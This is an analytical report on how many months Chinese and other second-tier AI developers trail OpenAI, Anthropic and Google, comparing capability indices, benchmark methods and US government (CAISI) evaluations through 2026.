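# How fast second-tier AI developers are catching up with the leading laboratories

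## The leading laboratories, their followers, and how the distance is measured

General-purpose AI models are programs that answer questions, write software and carry out office and research tasks. Three American companies build the most capable ones: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose AI arm, Google DeepMind, makes Gemini. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These three companies made all 18 models that raised the top ECI score between March 2023 and June 2026, with 13 from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google.

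The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly released model has reached by a given date, and these three companies are the leading laboratories. A second-tier developer is a company or institute that trains its own general-purpose models but does not currently set the frontier. There are dozens, most of them in China, and they tend to reach a given level of capability some months after the leaders. The length of this lag depends a good deal on what is measured.

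### The frontier in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has the best claim to first place. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranks it first of 74 models, with 65 points on its Intelligence Index (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out about a week later and took second place. It scored five points more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (59), according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google has since added Gemini 4 Neon to the same family as Carbon, as the software blogger Willison noted at its launch.

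The order changes often. On 27 October Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points. A day later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with 59 (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Anthropic regained it with Fable 5.2 twelve days after that. The order also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but rates it as bad at software engineering. Even Anthropic's own comparison, in *Claude Fable 5.2*, puts Carbon ahead on automating business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. It therefore makes most sense to treat the frontier as a level that the three companies share, give or take a few weeks.

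"Publicly released" is also a matter of degree. Google first gave Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders and opened it to everyone 13 days later, on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Anthropic offers the model behind Fable 5.2 under a second name, Claude Mythos 5.2, to organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research that apply for access (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The definition excludes models that a laboratory has built but not released.

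### Why the leaders cluster around San Francisco

OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google is in nearby Mountain View. Capital is probably the largest reason they are so close together. A developer has to pay for training long before it has a product to sell, and few places have investors who will fund that. Gul (2026) observes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that nearly all notable models in the United States have come from venture-backed companies or established technology giants.

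Some of the money arrives through cloud companies, which rent out computing power from their data centres. The three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are American. They supply laboratories with machines, sell the laboratories' models to their own business customers, and in several cases own part of the laboratory. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 through all three clouds. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so Google owns part of a direct competitor. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra through Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026).

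Access to chips also favors US developers. Nvidia, another company in the San Francisco Bay Area, designs most of the processors that developers use for training, and Google designs its own. US export rules limit which of these chips Chinese developers can buy. However, Gul notes that the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

Staff also tend to move between neighbouring employers or start new ones. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines. In August 2026 Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, two of Google's most senior engineers, left to start a company. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* found two other prominent Google researchers listed on the new company's website. Google DeepMind is an exception to the geographic clustering because, as the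 same article notes, it keeps large offices in London, but its new head reports directly to Google's chief executive in California.

Microsoft is a second-tier developer, but as an investor and a seller of computing power it earns money from the frontier whether or not its own models reach it. It first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and held about 27% of the company after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its cloud, Azure, provides OpenAI with computing power and sells OpenAI's models alongside Anthropic's. Microsoft also trains its own models, first the small Phi models and more recently a series called MAI, but these have not been near the frontier. Phi-4 scored 131 on Epoch's index in December 2024, the same month that OpenAI's o1 scored 143, and Epoch's list contains no later Microsoft model up to mid-August 2026.

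### The second tier, and open weights

A trained model consists mostly of its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. There are often hundreds of billions of them. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download such an open-weight model, customise it and run it on their own machines, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes. A closed model stays on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and customers send requests to it over the internet.

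The practical difference is whether a developer can still cut off access to a model after releasing it. Anthropic cut off customers' access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026 and later restored it, which would have been impossible if thousands of people had already copied the model's weights.

The table gives a recent model for each of the main second-tier developers. Most entries come from Epoch's list, which runs to mid-August 2026, so some of those developers may have newer models. The entries for Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai come from the October ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026).

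| Country | Developer | Recent model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Open, promised for early November |
| China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October 2026) | Open |
| China | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (by October 2026) | Open |
| China | Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max (August 2026) | Mixed across the Qwen family |
| China | MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | Open |
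| United States | xAI, part of SpaceX | Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | Closed |
| United States | Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 (August 2026) | Closed |
| United States | Thinking Machines | Inkling (July 2026) | Open |
| United States | Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | Open |
| France | Mistral AI | Mistral Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | Mixed across its models |

China has many more than five developers. Gul also lists ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and several others, and contrasts them with an American industry in which a handful of companies hold nearly all the ability. Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have developers too, but Epoch's list has no Canadian or South Korean models and no Emirati one since May 2024. This is partly because Epoch can score only the models for which it has enough test results.

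The table also shows why comparing open models with closed ones is a poor substitute for comparing followers with leaders. Grok and Muse Spark are closed but behind, and OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 while keeping its best models closed. Many published estimates compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one, so they do not necessarily measure how far behind China, or the second tier as a whole, is.

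### Benchmarks and training compute

Most evidence about who is ahead comes from benchmarks, which give every model the same tasks and score the results by a fixed rule. FrontierCode 2.0 is a demanding example. Each of its 132 tasks comes from a real open-source software project and tests whether the project's maintainers would accept the model's change to their code. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that a model scores zero on a task if it fails one essential check, and that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 28%. Anthropic reports 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

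Once the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, it can no longer separate them, and researchers call it saturated. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, which allows comparisons over longer periods than any single benchmark could. Benchmarks are also vulnerable to contamination. If the questions or close copies of them were in a model's training data, a high score may show little more than memorization.

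Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer's computers perform while training a model. A common rule of thumb puts it at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Two developers who use the same compute can end up with quite different models, so the figure cannot replace a test. But it is easier to project into the future than a test score, because developers can increase it directly with more chips and money.

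### Gap and lag

The gap is the difference in score between two models on one scale at one date. The lag is the same distance expressed in time.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 with an ECI of 157.3, about five points below Claude Fable 5, which had the highest score on Epoch AI's list at that date, 162.5. Kimi K3's backward-looking lag is the time since a model on the list first scored at least 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did so on 5 March, which makes the lag a little over four months. This estimate is uncertain because Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. With the leaders' scores held fixed, the low end would imply a lag of seven months and the high end a lag of less than three.

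The forward-looking lag is the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier. Let F(t) be the frontier's score at date t, and let s be the score of a model that a follower releases on that date.

- The gap is F(t) − s.
- The backward-looking lag is t − u, where u is the first date on which the frontier scored at least s.
- The forward-looking lag is v − t, where v is the first date on which the follower scores at least F(t).

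If the frontier and the follower each improve at a steady rate, the backward-looking lag equals the gap divided by the frontier's rate, and the forward-looking lag equals the gap divided by the follower's rate. The two lags are equal only if both improve at the same rate.

A backward-looking lag can be much shorter than the time second-tier developers take to match a frontier model. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with a score of 139.7. The first frontier model to pass that level was o1, which Epoch dates to 17 December 2024, so R1's backward-looking lag was five weeks. But o1 scored 142.7, and no second-tier model matched that until xAI's Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, almost seven months after o1. An updated R1 came within a point of o1's score in late May, which is inside the margin of error, so five months is also defensible. On either count, the five-week lag would have been wrong by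 several months as a forecast of when second-tier developers would match o1.

The gap and the lag can also move in opposite directions, because the frontier's speed changes. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose about 14 ECI points a year after September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. A separate Epoch analysis found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled since April 2024.

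A hypothetical follower releases two models some years apart. The first scores 126 when the frontier is at 130 and has been rising by 6 points a year. It is 4 points behind, and the frontier was at 126 eight months earlier. The second scores 153 when the frontier is at 160 and has been rising by 14 points a year. It is 7 points behind, but the frontier was at 153 only six months earlier. The company is now further behind in points but two months closer in time. Both measures are accurate, which is one reason people looking at the same models disagree about whether followers are catching up. The six-month lag also doesn't determine when the company will reach 160. That would take another six months if the company improves by 14 points a year, and more than eight if it improves by 10.

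Another drawback of score gaps is that they depend on the scale. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of it. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, though no model had changed. The 12-point figure also counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet published the weights it had promised. 杨 reported that the best model people could download scored 32 against the leader's 58, a gap of 26. Lags also depend on the choice of test, but they are measured in months, which mean the same thing on every benchmark.

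### Why the lag matters for forecasting

A lag gives an estimate of when many people will be able to do what only a few companies can do now. Suppose that in December 2026 a leading laboratory's model learns to find and exploit security holes in common software, and that followers are six months behind in this skill. Other developers should then have it around June 2027, so the software's owners have roughly until then to fix the holes. The leader's precautions are also only effective for about that long. Anthropic has Fable 5.2 pass many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models. This limits what people can do with Fable 5.2, but not what they can do with an equally capable model whose weights anyone can download and whose safeguards anyone can remove.

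A capability becomes "available to many" in stages, however. It may first reach a second company's paid service, then downloadable weights, and only later a machine that an ordinary person owns. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates the lag for the last two stages. In October 2025 open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average, while in August 2025 models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed it by up to a year.

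The lag in overall scores may also be the wrong measure for a specific capability. In May 2026 Epoch put the average lag of the best open-weight models at four months on its general index, and in October it put their lag in cyber skills at six to seven months. The cyber figure is the better starting point for the software owners above. It is still a backward-looking lag, so using it to set a deadline means assuming that followers will advance from their current level to the leaders' about as fast as the leaders did.

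## Indices that combine many benchmarks

Most published estimates of the lag come from an index, a single score that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Chinese models that set clear national records in 2026 were about four to eight months behind the frontier when they came out. Some of the same models have had much shorter lags on the Artificial Analysis index. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, reports a gap of 3% and no lag. These figures differ mainly because the indices use different tests and weightings.

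### How one score comes out of many tests

A plain average of benchmark results breaks down when models have taken different tests, because a model that took only easy ones gets a high average. Examiners have the same problem with pupils who sat different papers. They deal with it through item response theory, a branch of statistics that gives each pupil an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer then depends only on the difference between the two:

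P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. As ability rises the chance approaches 100% along an S-shaped (logistic) curve.

Epoch AI treats AI models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions. A benchmark result is a fraction between 0 and 1, so the formula predicts a score and not the chance of one right answer. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes the two numbers that each benchmark gets. One is its difficulty D, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The other is a slope α, which measures how sharply scores rise around that point. For a model with capability C:

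predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that together best predict all the observed results, so nobody sets the difficulties by hand. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI only scores models that have at least four results.

Suppose two models have capabilities of 150 and 158, and two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2. On the easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 130, the models would score 98.2% and 99.6%. On the harder one, with a difficulty of 154, they would score 31% and 69%. The same eight-point gap in capability produces a difference of 1.4 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 38 on the harder one, so easy tests add little to the fit's estimates of strong models.

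The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero point or unit, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score such as 157 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores. In theory, a ten-point gap represents the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR. If that still holds, a model eight points ahead can complete tasks about three times as long.

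Because Epoch estimates all scores together, new results change existing ones. Moonshot's first Kimi K2 scored 134.8 in Epoch's October 2025 table and 140.6 in the September 2026 version. Most changes are smaller, but the lag between the same two models can differ from one version of the table to another.

### How far behind Chinese models have been

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese score so far and calculated how long it had been since the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal.

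The maximum lag of 14 months was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model matched until May 2024. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The seven-month average therefore includes an unusually long gap that hasn't recurred.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, scored 145.05 in the table behind the seven-month estimate. The first model to pass that score was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and was released on 16 April 2025, 204 days (6.7 months) earlier. OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March 2025) had scored 142.3 and 144.0. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, released the same day as o3, scored 0.13 points below K2 Thinking.

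The confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 142.8 to 147.0. At the low end, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached its level, and the lag grows to 7.4 months. At the high end, o3 falls short, and the match is xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025, only 3.9 months earlier. The range of lags is lopsided because the frontier moves in jumps, so any score between 144.1 and 146.7 would have given the same 6.7-month lag.

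Epoch's newer table, with data from 1 September 2026, still gives a central estimate of 6.7 months for the lag. Kimi K2 Thinking has moved up to 146.1 and o3 to 147.1, and no earlier model in the table changes the estimate. The range is now 4.9 to 7.2 months, because OpenAI's o3-pro, from 10 June 2025, is the first model to reach the top of the interval.

### Two ways to count, and newer figures

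A follower's score nearly always falls between the scores of two frontier models, and the lag depends on which model's release date it is counted from. Counting from the higher-scoring model gives a low estimate, because the leading laboratories may have been capable of the follower's score before that model came out. Counting from the lower-scoring model gives a high estimate, and scaling01 reports both.

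The choice of comparison model matters most just after a large advance at the frontier. DeepSeek's R1 was five weeks behind o1 but more than four months behind o1-mini, the model below it. Epoch's method seems closer to counting from the model below, since the minimum lag it reports is four months.

The table shows the results of both methods on Epoch AI's September 2026 data. It includes every Chinese model since R1 that raised the Chinese record by at least one point.

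| Model | Released | ECI | Months since the first frontier model at or above it | Months since the last frontier model below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | May 2025 | 142.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
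| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.4 | 7.8 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

The averages are 4.9 and 6.5 months. The lag shrank between March and July 2026, but Kimi K3's 4.4 months is still longer than the 3.3 months of Alibaba's Qwen3 a year earlier. Intervals as wide as Kimi K2 Thinking's make a lasting trend in either direction hard to see. *On Kimi K3*, a review on the forum LessWrong, noted that scaling01's preliminary, unofficial score for the model lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Epoch's later score is almost two points higher, so Kimi K3 may be somewhat above the line.

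These lags are measured on the day of release, and they grow until the next record. By 1 September 2026, no Chinese model on Epoch's list had beaten Kimi K3, whose score was almost six months behind. Epoch's averages include these waiting periods, so they are longer than the release-day lags would suggest. The two Chinese flagships that followed Kimi K3 were also further behind when they came out. Counting from the model above, the lag was 4.9 months for Qwen 3.8 Max and 6.2 months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro update of 13 August. The table ends before Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

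### How four months can go with eight points

Epoch AI estimates a shorter lag for open-weight models than for China, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models in its data had open weights. In October 2025 it published an average lag of three months for open-weight models (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months). The average gap in scores was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. There was no measurable gap for part of 2024, because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

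In May, Edwards and Emberson (2026) updated Epoch's estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, reporting a four-month lag and an average gap of 8 points. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling behind, because four months is well inside the October estimate's interval and the method had changed. The October estimate averaged over score levels since 2023, while the May estimate averaged over the days from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

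Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, on 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026. At the frontier's long-run pace of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take about seven months. Both figures suggest that four months is too short.

Most of the difference comes from a lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI built many alternative datasets by randomly resampling the real benchmark results, and refitted the index to each. An open model counted as level with an older frontier model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these refits. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

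Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in the May table, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The first frontier model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. Under the lenient rule, Kimi K2.6 could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, and perhaps with GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), released the month after Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag would be measured from a later release.

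The rest of the difference probably comes from how fast the frontier was rising that spring. In the September data, the frontier rose 6.6 points between 11 December 2025 and 23 April 2026, or about 18 points a year. At that rate, it gains eight points in a little over five months.

The six-month figure is better for comparison with other backward-looking lags in this field, because most of them use central scores. The four-month figure is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the uncertainty in the data.

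Epoch gives two reasons why even six months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public tests. (The US government's testers at CAISI use unpublished questions to avoid this problem.) Leading laboratories also hold back some of their best models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, who puts its capability at about 161. Anthropic released a model of that level, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, three and a half months later.

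### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis chooses the tests in its index and their weights by hand, and reports a score between 0 and 100. In July 2026, tasks for AI agents and short coding problems made up 58% of the weight. scaling01 objects that this weighting ignores how difficult and how informative each test is, and reads the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, not general ability. The index has the advantage of speed, with a score for Kimi K3 available within about a day of the launch, when Epoch had only a few preliminary results.

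The programmer yaroslavvb (2026) used this index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* to calculate the backward-looking lag behind closed models for each open-weight model that beat all earlier open-weight models. On 17 June 2026, the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with 51 points, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. At face value, the lag shrank by about two-thirds in 18 months.

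With the same counting rule, Epoch's index gives nearly the opposite result for the same two models. DeepSeek-V3 was 3.4 months behind and GLM-5.2 was 6.9 months behind.

| Model | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |

Noise in Epoch's scores can't explain this. Across GLM-5.2's whole 90% interval, its lag varies only from 6.1 to 8.3 months, and Epoch scores GPT-5.4 more than four points higher.

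For DeepSeek-V3, Epoch's figure is more credible. The Artificial Analysis scores in this comparison come from tests that are hard for the models of 2026, so older models are bunched near the bottom of the scale, and yaroslavvb warns that the order of the oldest ones is noisy. Epoch includes older benchmarks that could separate them. For GLM-5.2, both figures may be right because the indices measure different skills. The model was closer to the frontier in coding and agent tasks than in the wider range of skills that Epoch covers. But the 3.4-month figure predates the October 2026 rebuild, which widened the leaders' advantage, so it is probably too short even for the skills that index is meant to measure.

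Kimi K3's measured lag also depends on the index. scaling01 found it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for the model, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested long documents or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. A company choosing a model to write its software could reasonably use the shorter lag, but that figure is a poor guide to when Chinese models will match American ones in every area.

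The two indices are closely correlated, so scaling01 used Kimi K3's Artificial Analysis score to predict its Epoch score, and got 158.3. A direct estimate from the first benchmark results gave 155.5, and Epoch later arrived at 157.3. The first two figures differ by only 2.8 points, but at 14 points a year that is almost two and a half months, about half of the lag that scaling01 was trying to measure.

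### Separate tests for separate periods

The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks no single index should cover all years, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history into an early period, a reasoning period that began with o1-preview, and an agent period that began with Claude Opus 4.5. For each period, they chose about four benchmarks, scaled the scores so that the best result on each was 100, and averaged them. They then measured how long open models took to match the period's first closed model, which is a forward-looking lag observed after the fact.

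At the start of the early period, Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and open models did not close that gap until July 2024. In the reasoning period, R1 began 12.1 points behind, and its update caught up with o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the third period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each period.

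Three periods are weak evidence for such a rule, and the result for the last one depends on the starting model. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the tests behind the rule, and open models took six months to match it, which is less than 8.5 months but more than half of it. On Epoch's index, the lag grew. R1 passed o1-preview after 4.3 months, while no open-weight model reached GPT-5.2's score until Kimi K3, seven months after GPT-5.2 came out.

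SemiAnalysis' explanation for the pattern is more persuasive than the halving. A leading laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up until the next jump. A lag measured just after a jump will therefore differ from one measured just before the next, even if nothing has changed in the long run. SemiAnalysis also acknowledges a limit of its composite. Kimi K3 may score higher on it than Claude Fable 5, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

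### Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages

The financial press most often cites figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, which expresses China's gap with the US as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported in July that the gap had fallen from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. By October it was about 3%, after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

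This is reasonable evidence that Chinese models gained ground on whatever tests Bloomberg Intelligence used. ChinaTechNews mentions Chinese successes on LiveBench, a public ranking of language models, but neither report explains how the firm calculates the percentage, so we can't convert 3% into months.

It isn't clear that a 3% gap is small. In the example with two hypothetical benchmarks, the weaker model was eight capability points behind on both, but its score was 1.4% lower on the easy one and 55% lower on the hard one. A percentage gap can therefore shrink because both countries' models are approaching the top score. On a scale without a true zero, such as the ECI, the percentage also depends on where zero is set. Kimi K3's ECI is 3% below Claude Fable 5's, but the same results would put it 8% below if Epoch had set its two anchor models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150.

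Percentages from different tests also can't be combined into one trend. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, and Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% two months later. These figures don't show that the gap tripled in the spring.

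## Government tests with unpublished questions

Many of the tests behind these indices have public questions, which the people who train the models can read. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, includes some unpublished questions in its tests. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about two months behind.

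### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held-out benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests abstract reasoning with puzzles whose rule the model has to work out from a few examples. CAISI used the benchmark's "semi-private" set, which a limited number of outside parties may have seen.

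| Benchmark | Domain | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimate from part of the test) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | Unpublished | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
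| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Reasoning | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall score | | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics contests and beat Claude Opus 4.6 on each. On the held-out tests, it trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. The gap was wider, at 39 points, on the public cyber test.

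The mathematics results are weak evidence of parity. The three contests have 30, 55 and 58 problems at an advanced high-school level, and every model in the table scored at least 90%. In the smallest contest, one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, which is more than V4's deficit there.

CAISI also capped the amount of text that models could read and write on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. The limit was one million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads adds 0.23, and every token of input, including repeats, adds 0.02. For example, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 new ones, but rereads its history until its total input reaches 20 million, has used 715,000 weighted tokens.

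A shared cap matters because developers can often raise a score by letting the model work longer. According to *On Kimi K3*, all of Moonshot's published scores for Kimi K3 are at maximum effort and typically took many more tokens than the leading American models use on similar tests. However, a customer could give a cheaper model more tokens for the same money, and the cap prevents CAISI's capability scores from reflecting that.

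To combine the results, CAISI used a simpler model similar to Epoch's logistic model. It treats each task, rather than each benchmark, as a question with its own difficulty. The five domains had equal weight, as did the benchmarks within each domain. ARC-AGI-2 is the only reasoning test in the table, so it may have carried up to a fifth of the total weight, and PortBench up to a tenth. The full fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, seven more benchmarks than the table lists.

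V4's overall score was similar to GPT-5's, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. CAISI reads DeepSeek's own technical report as putting V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. That gap is close to the 2.2 months yaroslavvb calculated for V4 from the Artificial Analysis index.

### What a lead of 460 points means

CAISI's scale is based on odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. For a lead of Δ points:

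odds ratio = 10^(Δ/400)

GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, which makes its odds of solving a given task about 14 times higher (10^1.15). On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which is 199 points ahead of V4, would succeed about 76% of the time.

The difference grows when a job consists of several such tasks that must all succeed. If the outcomes are independent, V4 would finish a job of five tasks 3% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 71%. The lead nearly disappears on easy tasks, as it does on Epoch's scale, so high-school mathematics problems can't distinguish the two models.

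The odds ratio applies to single tasks, and differences on whole benchmarks are smaller. On PortBench, for example, the step from 44% to 78% multiplies the odds by only about 4.5. The statistical model predicts this because a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose that both models always solve the easiest third of the tasks, neither ever solves the hardest third, and V4 solves half of the remaining third. V4 then scores 50% overall and GPT-5.5 scores 64%, although GPT-5.5 has 14 times V4's odds of solving each task in the remaining third.

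### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) rated the model as comparable to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so it was about six months behind. At face value, Chinese developers had narrowed the gap with the frontier by two months in the eight weeks since V4.

Part of that gain probably comes from a change of tests. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench, a public cyber test. On the eight benchmarks given to both models, GLM-5.2 scored only about 1.5 percentage points higher on average. Most of that difference came from CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4's score was an estimate. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower than V4 (42% against 44%), well within the margin of error. So small an improvement is unlikely to represent the four months of progress between GPT-5 and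 GPT-5.2. The six-month figure is still plausible, since GLM-5.2 is 6.9 months behind on Epoch's index.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, far below the 60% that Opus 4.6, an older model than either, had scored in May. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 was only about four points behind Opus 4.6.

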